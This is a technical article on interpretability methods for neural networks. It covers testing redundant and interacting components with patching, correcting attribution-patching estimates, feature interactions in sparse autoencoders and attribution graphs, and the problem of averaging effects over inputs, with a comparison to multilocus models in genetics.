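The last row shows why comparing single scores isn't enough. The researcher should also noise all the seemingly unimportant components together and compare the resulting loss in performance with the sum of their single scores. For example, if each of three routes is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one or two of them has no effect, and performance drops only when all three are removed.

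A joint loss well above the sum of the single scores suggests redundancy, unless some of those scores are clearly negative, in which case one component may be counteracting another. A joint loss below the sum suggests that the components depend on each other. If the joint loss equals the sum, positive and negative interactions may still have cancelled out, so it can help to split the group and repeat the comparison. It can also help to try a second kind of corrupted prompt, since changing the prompt alone moved an induction head in the IOI circuit from outside the top 26 to second place.

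## Checking gradient estimates of patching

Patching every component in both directions takes hundreds of runs for one pair of prompts, so researchers studying larger models usually start with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. These estimates may differ from the effects of actually patching the components. Even an exact estimate may not reveal the mechanism, because turning off only one of the lamp's two switches has no effect. Most repairs to attribution patching address only the errors in the estimates.

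### Gradients on a ceiling

The function y = min(1, 2x) rises with x until y reaches 1. At x = 1, a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is zero and attribution patching gives x a score of zero. But setting x to 0 lowers y from 1 to 0. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses a similar example to explain integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline and multiplies it by the total change in the input. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, which is the true effect.

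For y = min(1, x₁ + x₂), a graded OR, with both inputs at 1, both gradients are again zero. Here they are correct, since removing either input leaves y at 1. The second derivatives are also zero, so a correction based on them adds nothing. Integrated gradients gives a different result only if both inputs move together. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 until the halfway point and 0 afterwards, so each input scores 0.5.

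The product y = x₁x₂ has the opposite problem. At (1, 1), both gradients are 1, and setting either input to 0 lowers y by 1. Each estimate is therefore exact, but their sum is twice the effect of setting both inputs to 0.

| Function, with every input at 1 | Gradient estimate per input | Exact single effect | Integrated gradients, all inputs moving | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, 2x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
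| min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives both routes of the OR some credit, but its scores are the same for the OR, the product and the plain sum.

Ceilings like these are common in trained networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gradually brightened images from black to normal and recorded the output of Inception, an image classifier. For most images, the output had levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The scores before the final softmax levelled off too, so softmax alone can't be the cause.

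Researchers use two versions of integrated gradients in language models, and they measure different things. The first moves a single head's activation from clean to corrupted and keeps everything else clean. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that this recovers the exact effect of patching that head, given enough steps. Ten steps for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the second version, which takes less compute because it scores all components at once, averaging gradients along the line between the corrupted and clean inputs. Its scores include interactions, as in the table above, so they can differ from single patching effects without being wrong.

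### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for components that matter when patched but receive a low gradient score. They treated these low scores as the most serious errors because a researcher can check a high-scoring component by patching it, but finding one that was wrongly scored low could require patching every component. On a 1,024-token prompt, the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

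Saturated attention is one cause of error in these estimates. A head computes a score for each token by comparing a query with the token's key, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. When only one key changes, its token's weight follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes, and the curve is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose that patching a key lowers its score, measured relative to the other tokens, from 6 to −2. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.02.

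The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly for each patched query or key, then multiply the resulting change in attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention components.

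The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues disrupt the cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, calculating a separate estimate for each blocked layer and averaging the absolute values. In a model with 24 layers, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and the other 22 estimates stay at 0.01. Their formula divides the sum by 23, which gives 0.053. This is still only about half the true effect, but it makes the component harder to overlook. The method requires an extra backward pass for every layer.

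This repair improved the estimates most for three neurons in Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

Both repairs are meant to estimate the exact effect of patching one component. Kramár and colleagues note that self-repair can make this effect small for components that matter, and that such cases would not count as errors in their tests.

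### How softmax hides a shared signal

Softmax can also create an OR inside a single attention head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head has attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the first token's score moves all the attention to the second token, and the output stays at 1. Removing the first two scores moves all the attention to the third token, and the output falls to 0.

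The gradient for the score aⱼ shows why these tokens get no credit:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Here z is the output, s is an attention weight and g is the gradient with respect to that weight. If every token with substantial weight has the same g, the differences between the g values are zero, and so is the gradient. Recomputing the softmax for one key also gives zero. The first weight falls by 0.5, the second rises by 0.5, and their effects on the output cancel, so zero is the correct answer for a single patch.

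Edin and colleagues therefore try to estimate the effect of removing several scores together. Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), divides the attention scores by 2 before calculating the softmax gradient. This spreads the weights more evenly, so tokens with different values contribute to the sum. If the three scores are 4, 4 and 0, lowering both 4s to 0 reduces the output by 0.324. The exact effects of lowering each 4 alone sum to 0.017, and the ordinary gradient estimates sum to 0.036. The modified estimates sum to 0.119, which is closer to the joint effect but still much too small.

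GIM also corrects for products. If a query of 12 and a key of 15 both come from the same input, their product is 180. The gradient credits the input with 180 through the query and another 180 through the key, totalling 360, so GIM divides by 2. Edin and colleagues call this an oversimplification, because one component may affect the query much more than the key. A third change holds the layer normalisation scale fixed, which removes the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to changes in that scale.

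They found an average of 65 to 1,200 cases of this softmax self-repair per input, depending on the model and dataset. The counts also depend on thresholds they chose, including the one for treating a weight as substantial.

GIM's benchmark results show how far single and joint effects can differ. The benchmark keeps a model's highest-scoring connections and measures how well they preserve its performance. With the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice questions, GIM scored 2.47, while exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.85. On the IOI task, GIM scored 2.02 and exact patching 1.21 with the same model, but with GPT-2 small GIM scored slightly lower, at 2.24 compared with 2.30. The softmax change may not be the main reason for GIM's results, since dropping it in separate tests on input tokens usually did less harm than dropping either of the other two changes.

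Zhang and Wang instead compared GIM with the exact effects of patching single heads. GIM was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. These results are compatible, because a method that credits components for joint effects should disagree with single patches whenever components interact.

### Correcting for curvature

The correction that Zhang and Wang propose aims at the single effect. Let M be the output, δ the change that patching makes to a component's activation, and H the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to that activation. The exact effect is then

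effect = ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only ∇M·δ. The correction adds ½δᵀHδ, which leaves an error that shrinks with the cube of the size of δ. Calculating the full Hessian H would take a lot of computation, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product Hδ, which a second backward pass gives by differentiating ∇M·δ. In the reported tests, the whole calculation took just under three times as long as attribution patching.

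Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

If the estimate is 0.5 and the correction is −0.4, then R = 0.8 and the corrected estimate is 0.1. An R near zero suggests the original estimate is accurate, while an R near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

It matters that H covers the whole network after the component, not just the neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the final output was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). A simpler correction that used only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

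A single correction can overshoot for large changes. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps, recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each, and adds the results. In theory, the remaining error falls as 1/K². The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
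|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual questions | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The error for Llama-3.1-8B fell by 82% on IOI but hardly changed on factual questions. Smaller steps also did not always reduce the error. For Pythia-410M on IOI, integrated gradients on one head at a time had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, although more steps should bring the estimate closer to the exact effect. Something other than step size probably limits accuracy there.

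### The terms that contain the OR

The correction covers how a component's effect changes as that component itself changes. When two components change together, the expansion has another term:

change ≈ ∇₁M·δ₁ + ∇₂M·δ₂ + ½δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

The correction for component 1 is ½δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁, and the correction for component 2 is ½δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂. The last term measures how a change in one component alters the effect of the other, and is not part of either correction. Reversing its sign gives the second-order estimate of their interaction.

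For a smooth version of the lamp, y = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, only the last term, H₁₂δ₁δ₂, is nonzero at (1, 1). Both gradients are zero there, and so are H₁₁ and H₂₂. Removing both inputs means δ₁ = δ₂ = −1. Since H₁₂ = −1, the last term is (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is the entire joint effect. Correcting each input separately would still give both a score of zero. The reliability score requires dividing by zero here. Zhang and Wang treat such a component as unreliable, but the correction they would then apply is also zero.

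They acknowledge leaving out these cross terms, and say that the terms affect the results for whole circuits but not the ranking of single components. The number of Hessian-vector products needed to measure all the terms grows with the square of the number of components. Methods such as Integrated Hessians estimate cross terms, but for a different purpose.

However, according to the software's description, the program calculates one Hessian-vector product for all components at once and reads each component's correction from its part of the result. If this is literally true, component 1 would receive ½δ₁ᵀ(H₁₁δ₁ + H₁₂δ₂), which includes half of the cross term. In the smooth lamp, each input would then score −0.5. These scores would reveal the OR but would no longer estimate single effects. Anyone using the method should check which version the code calculates.

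Even cross terms at the starting point can miss an OR. For y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), H₁₂ is zero because small changes to either input or both leave y at 1.

### Choosing between an estimate, a correction and a real run

Nanda proposed attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and expected it to work well for small components such as heads but badly for the whole residual stream. The median errors that Zhang and Wang measured in Pythia-410M support that expectation.

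| What the researcher patches | Attribution patching | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Attribution patching is usually accurate enough to shortlist heads, or neurons measured after their activation function. Correction is most useful for neurons measured before the activation function and for components near the shortlist's cut-off. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 ranks 7th on IOI by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 is a clear sign that the estimate may be wrong, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

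The warning is less precise in general. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. If the correction is larger than the original estimate, that is a reason to use several steps or patch the component directly.

A few real patches can also improve the estimates for components that the researcher doesn't patch. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B. They chose some of these from across the range of estimates and used the median error in this sample to adjust the estimates for all the unpatched neurons. The average error was 17–26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates.

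The sample has to be representative. Adjusting by the median error of only the highest-scoring neurons made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Corrections carried over from earlier prompts were also unreliable. They cut the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on IOI. Zhang and colleagues add that measuring single effects accurately doesn't guarantee that the chosen components will work together as a circuit.

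Real patching is better for whole layers, which are few and respond less linearly. Researchers also need it before claiming that a shortlisted component matters. For components left off the list, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets to put an upper limit on how large a missed single effect could be, but two redundant routes can both pass that test because their true single effects are zero. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly points out that one score per connection doesn't show whether its effect depends on another connection. Researchers therefore still need to noise the low-scoring components together and compare the result with their exact single effects. A comparison with gradient estimates would mix interactions with errors in the gradients.

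## Checking sparse dictionaries and the graphs built on them

A researcher can also remove features of a sparse dictionary. Unlike heads and layers, these features depend on the dictionary's training, so the same mechanism can show an interaction in one dictionary and none in another.

### A sum of features and a sum of effects

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form of a sparse autoencoder. For an activation h with feature weights z and reconstruction ĥ, the encoder, decoder and training loss are:

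z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + S(z)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix and the b terms are learned constants. The function σ sets most weights to zero, and S is the sparsity penalty. In the TopK version, σ keeps only the k largest weights and there is no penalty.

The decoder assumes that an activation is a sum of features. Adding up the scores of single features makes the separate assumption that the rest of the network responds to the features additively. Suppose h = a·d₁ + b·d₂ and the next layer computes the OR of a and b. A dictionary with directions d₁ and d₂ reconstructs h perfectly, but when a and b are both on, each feature scores zero, as each switch does in the lamp example.

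Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the second assumption fails. They removed each of the 16 most active features at one token position with probability one half, then fitted an additive model to the output. Across three language models and six tasks, it typically left between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variance unexplained at the main layers tested, which are in the second half of each model. At the earliest layers tested, it left 11–32%. Random rotations of the same directions usually showed this difference too, so part of it comes from the number of layers still to run. The learned features still left less variance unexplained than the rotations in all 18 comparisons at the main layers. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the learned features left 2.2% and the rotations 12.0%.

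At this removal rate, an OR of two features would leave 33% unexplained and an OR of eight would leave 97%, so ORs like these can't account for most of the variation at the later layers. But a small OR alongside large additive effects would barely change the residual. The experiment also left everything outside the 16 features in place, including any backups.

The additive model fit much worse when Ma and colleagues added features to steer Llama-3.1 8B. They combined 16 published steering directions, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model left 64% of the variance unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. Both figures include some fitting error. Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, which adds a threshold to the output.

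### How one gate becomes one feature or several

Let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1. One dictionary might have a feature for each signal. Another might have three features, computed as follows, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

A only = ReLU(a − b)

B only = ReLU(b − a)

both = ReLU(a + b − 1)

If the third feature's direction is d₁ + d₂, the two dictionaries reconstruct all four combinations equally well. The second never has more than one active feature, so training for sparsity can favour it. If directions are scaled to length 1 and the penalty is the sum of the weights, the penalty when both signals are on is 2 for the first dictionary and √2 for the second.

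The effect of removing a feature depends on the choice of dictionary. In the table, both signals are on, and removing all the active features always lowers the output by 1.

| Dictionary | Active features | Single losses for an OR | Single losses for an AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| A only, B only, both | Both | 1 | 1 |

With the second dictionary, the OR and the AND give the same result, and no pair of active features is left to test. Inputs with only one signal on still distinguish them, because the OR then outputs 1 and the AND outputs 0. But the OR now looks like a mixture mechanism, with a different feature responsible for the output on each kind of input.

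*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so a single feature represents an AND of two digits. Removing the feature can show that it affects the output, but not that both digits are needed to activate it. Features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for sums ending in 5, which makes an OR whose two inputs are never active on the same problem.

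Feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a general one, can hide a shared role in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for US cities, for example, might be inactive on New York and Los Angeles. Removing it would then have no effect on a prompt about New York, where the New York feature also carries the general information.

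A zero score can therefore mean that a feature was inactive, so researchers should check its activation before suspecting redundancy. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand. Removing a whole group at once gives a better estimate of the general concept's effect, but the result depends on who chose the group.

### A product written as a sum

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use "Starbucks" as an example of a meaning that isn't the sum of "star" and "coffee". Suppose an activation is

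h = a·d₁ + b·d₂ + ab·d₃

where a is the star signal, b is the coffee signal and d₃ is a direction for the brand. The directions are perpendicular and of length 1, and the signals are independent and each on half the time. A dictionary with only a star feature and a coffee feature can't produce the product ab. The best it can do is tilt both features towards d₃, which gives ab ≈ ½a + ½b − ¼.

| Star, coffee | True product | Sum of features | Residual |
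|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| One on | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both on | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 |

The mean squared residual is 1/16, a third of the product's variance of 3/16. But the whole activation has a variance of 11/16, so the dictionary explains 10/11 of it, or 91%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct the activation well overall and still miss much of a product. Adding a brand feature that reads d₃ removes the residual, but nothing in the dictionary then connects the brand to star and coffee.

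High explained variance doesn't guarantee correct features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with 3,200 known features. Three explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, but only 43% in a more realistic test where some features were much more common than others.

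One might look for missed products in the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues split this error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part made up 15–72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. In middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, larger dictionaries left a nonlinear remainder of about the same size. The features that new autoencoders learned from the remainder were also less interpretable than those learned from the linear part.

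But this split doesn't separate products from sums. In the Starbucks example, the residual equals h₃ − ½h₁ − ½h₂ + ¼, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the amounts of h along the three directions. This is a linear function of h, so the missed product counts as linear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error with a larger nonlinear share. We would expect this if the specialised dictionaries had learned more of the missing features, whether or not those features came from products.

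### Dictionaries with product terms

PolySAE, the method of Koromilas and colleagues, keeps the usual encoder but adds products of two and three features to the decoder:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

The learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ set the strength of the product terms, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The product directions share a small set of parameters, so they add about 3% to the size of a dictionary for GPT-2 small. With these terms, the dictionary can represent "Starbucks" as the product of its "star" and "coffee" features, without a separate feature for it.

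With the product terms, reconstruction error was higher in seven of 12 comparisons across four language models, lower in three and equal in two. This isn't strong evidence against products, since an ordinary dictionary can give each common product its own feature. The individual features were more useful for classifying text, with F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) about 8 points higher on average. An AI model rated 70,000 of the learned pairs on whether their product matched a sensible combined meaning, and 12% scored above 0.9.

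Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 small towards combined meanings. For example, adding the "canada" and "oil" directions led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. They added only the two features' ordinary directions, so the experiment does not test the product terms.

A bilinear autoencoder puts the products in the encoder instead. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, introduced it for finding curved structures in activations. Each feature is a weighted sum of squares:

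z = λ₁(v₁·h)² + λ₂(v₂·h)² + …

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) describes a sum of two squares as a detector for "v₁ and v₂", and a difference as one for "v₁ and not v₂". The threshold determines whether the sum acts as an AND or an OR, as it does for a linear probe.

In Qwen 3.5 (0.8B), features that combined several squares reconstructed activations better than features with only one square. But when Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders with different sparsity penalties, individual features agreed by only 15–50% between autoencoders, while the subspaces agreed by more than 90% for similar penalties. An interaction between two particular features may therefore not reappear in another dictionary. Dooms and colleagues left removal experiments to future work, so it isn't known whether the model uses these combinations.

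### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts the outputs of MLP layers from the residual stream. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values for the prompt, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The edges into a feature then sum exactly to its input.

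That input still has to pass a threshold, and the edges don't show how close it is to that threshold. Suppose a feature receives two edges of 1 each, and outputs its input if that exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. The graph has the same two edges whether the threshold is 0.5 or 1.5. At 0.5, removing one edge lowers the output from 2 to 1, and removing both lowers it to 0, so the effects add. At 1.5, removing either edge lowers the output from 2 to 0, so the feature computes an AND.

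The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining a wrong answer may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature was off. A backup that becomes active only after another component is removed would be missing for the same reason. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for features that would switch on after a single removal, or comparing pairs of prompts in which different features are active.

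Fixing the attention patterns removes a major source of products. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the main step in the computation. Ameisen and colleagues say that this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

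### Attention scores as products of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in this step. Before softmax, the score that a head gives a token is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query's activation when the key's is fixed, and the reverse. Writing both activations as sums of features gives

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(query) × zⱼ(key) × dᵢᵀW_QKdⱼ + bias and error terms

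where W_QK is a matrix specific to the head. Each term is a graded AND of one query feature and one key feature. The scores add over pairs of features, not over single features.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to remove it in roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they fixed the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate, which would be self-repair in attention.

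In a second prompt, about "Aunt Mary Sue", two separate query-key feature pairs raised the same attention scores. One matched "Mary" in the query with "token after Mary" in the key, and the other matched aunt-or-uncle features on both sides. Mixed pairs contributed little. If either pair alone were enough to determine where the head attends after softmax, this would be an OR of two ANDs, the arrangement in which every part scores zero under both noising and denoising.

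Attention can also check whether two things fit together. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, the "banana" and "yellow" features together raise the scores of one set of heads and lower those of another. Replacing "yellow" with "red" does the reverse. Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" took more steering than changing it from "Yes" to "No", so Kamath and colleagues suggest that "Yes" may require several checks to succeed, which would be an AND. The evidence is mixed, though, because scaling up the output of just one head could also change the answer.

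The method explains attention scores better than attention patterns. Softmax normalises scores across tokens, so a token can gain attention because another token's score fell, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Error terms also prevented Kamath and colleagues from tracing how Haiku recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reduces this problem by looking for a few interpretable subspaces where queries and keys align.

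### Removing features in pairs and triples

The most direct test for interactions between features is to remove them together. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, did this in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The study removed eight sets of three features, mostly related to the same biological process, and measured the effects on features in layer 17. It then calculated

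ratio = joint effect / sum of single effects

The average ratio for triples from the same process was 0.59, compared with a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs in earlier work. Of 5,000 effects on individual layer-17 features, 94.1% were subadditive (the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects), and only seven were larger than the sum. Kendiukhov concluded that the model is highly redundant and has "no higher-order logical gates" that need several of these features at once.

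The ratio doesn't support that conclusion, because removing the parts of an AND is subadditive, with a ratio of 1/3 for three parts. Only removing the parts of an OR is superadditive, so the near absence of superadditive effects is evidence against complete redundancy among the tested features, not against ANDs.

| Mechanism or result | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects that add up | 1 | 1 |
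| AND | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| OR | Above any limit | Above any limit |
| Separate effects, standardised as described below | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Geneformer | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Once two features had been removed, removing the third usually had little further effect. This also fits an AND, which has already failed by then. If the features were three interchangeable routes, removing the last one should have the largest effect.

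A chain of features could produce the same pattern. Each triple had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so removing an early feature may also weaken a later one. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a chain in the same model in which a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 drives one in layer 5, which drives a cell-division feature in layer 17. Adding the individual effects of the first two features would count their shared influence twice.

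The low ratios might come from the effect measure rather than an interaction. Kendiukhov used Cohen's d, a change in average activation divided by a standard deviation, but doesn't specify which standard deviation. Suppose it is the standard deviation of the change across cells, and that the features have equal effects that vary independently. Removing two features instead of one then doubles the average change but multiplies its standard deviation by √2. The ratio is therefore 1/√2, or 0.71, even though the changes add perfectly. For three features, it is 1/√3, or 0.58. Both values are close to the observed ones.

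A researcher could test this explanation by recalculating the ratios from unstandardised changes. If the ratios remained below 1, the researcher could remove the layer-0 feature while holding the later two at their original values, which would break any chain between them. The researcher could then start with all three features off and restore them one at a time. This would help identify an AND, since the effect should appear only when the last feature returns.

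## Checking for mechanisms that change from one input to another

Researchers usually average a component's effect over many inputs, whether they remove it alone or together with others. If the network uses different routes for different inputs, the average may not describe any of those routes. Suppose one component adds 1 to the output on 5% of inputs and nothing on the rest. Its average effect is 0.05, so it ranks below a component that adds 0.1 on every input.

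### What averages hide

Suppose a researcher removes each of two heads on six prompts and records how far the correct answer's logit falls.

| Prompt | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute effect | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Head A matters only for prompt 1, but averaging its effect across prompts makes it look like a small contributor to every one. Head B helps on three prompts and does equal harm on the other three, so its effects average to zero.

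The mean absolute effect, which ignores signs before averaging, detects head B. But it gives head B the same score as a head that helps by 0.9 on every prompt, and it still gives head A the same score as a head that adds 0.2 on every prompt. Noise also no longer cancels out, so a head with no effect whose measurements vary around zero with a standard deviation of s has a mean absolute effect of about 0.8s.

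Averaging can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Programs that search for circuits typically score every connection between components on each input, average each connection's scores across inputs, and keep the connections with the highest averages. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) applied this procedure to Llama-3.1-8B with a dataset that was half addition problems and half entity-binding questions, such as "Which object is in box D?" They measured faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains after noising everything outside the circuit.

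| Inputs used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither. A faithful circuit can therefore be two mechanisms joined together.

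### Locus heterogeneity

Geneticists have the same problem when different families have the same illness because of variants at different loci, which they call locus heterogeneity. Neil Risch compared this with other ways for loci to combine in *Linkage strategies for genetically complex traits. I. Multilocus models* (1990). If a person's genotype contributes a factor x at one locus and y at another, the three models for the risk of illness are

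additive: x + y

multiplicative: xy

heterogeneity: 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) = x + y − xy

The heterogeneity model is an OR of two independent causes, with the same formula as the lamp. It differs from the additive model by xy, which is tiny when both causes are rare. If x and y are each 1%, the additive model gives a risk of 2% and the heterogeneity model gives 1.99%. If each is 50%, the figures are 100% and 75%.

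Risch's test uses λ, the risk to a patient's relatives divided by the risk in the population. The table gives the excess risk, λ − 1, for an example in which each locus alone would triple a sibling's risk. In this example, the two loci are independent and equally important, and the effects of a person's two copies at each locus add together.

| Relative of a patient | One locus | Two loci, additive | Two loci, multiplicative |
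|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| Sibling | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Half-sibling | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| First cousin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

With one locus or two additive loci, the excess risk halves at each step. It falls faster in the multiplicative model because the λ values of the two loci multiply (3 × 3 − 1 = 8 for siblings). Heterogeneity between rare causes gives almost the same pattern as the additive model, so this test can't distinguish the two.

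For schizophrenia, the excess risk to identical twins is more than twice the excess risk to siblings. *Multi-locus models of genetic risk of disease* describes this as Risch's reason for preferring the multiplicative model. The result counts against a simple mixture of rare causes, but whether it shows an interaction depends on the scale. Clayton (2012), in *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models*, points out that factors which add on one scale interact on another. For example, risks that multiply will add on a logarithmic scale. Clayton also compared a range of scales using the known loci for type 1 diabetes, and found that the best fit was slightly below multiplicative and that the data clearly did not support adding the risks.

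Geneticists can test for mixed causes more directly by scoring each family separately. A family's LOD score is the base-10 logarithm of how many times more probable its data are if a given marker lies near a disease gene than if it doesn't. The scores are added across families, so families whose disease has another cause can cancel the evidence for the marker. If two families score 1.5 each and two score −2 each, the total is −1, which counts against the marker.

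To allow for heterogeneity, a geneticist can assume that only a fraction α of families have the cause near this marker. Each family's score then becomes

log₁₀(α × 10^LOD + 1 − α)

With α = ½, the four scores are about 1.21, 1.21, −0.30 and −0.30, and the total rises to 1.83. The data are about 68 times more probable if half the families have this cause than if none do. Choosing α to fit the data can only raise the total, so the threshold for accepting the result should be stricter.

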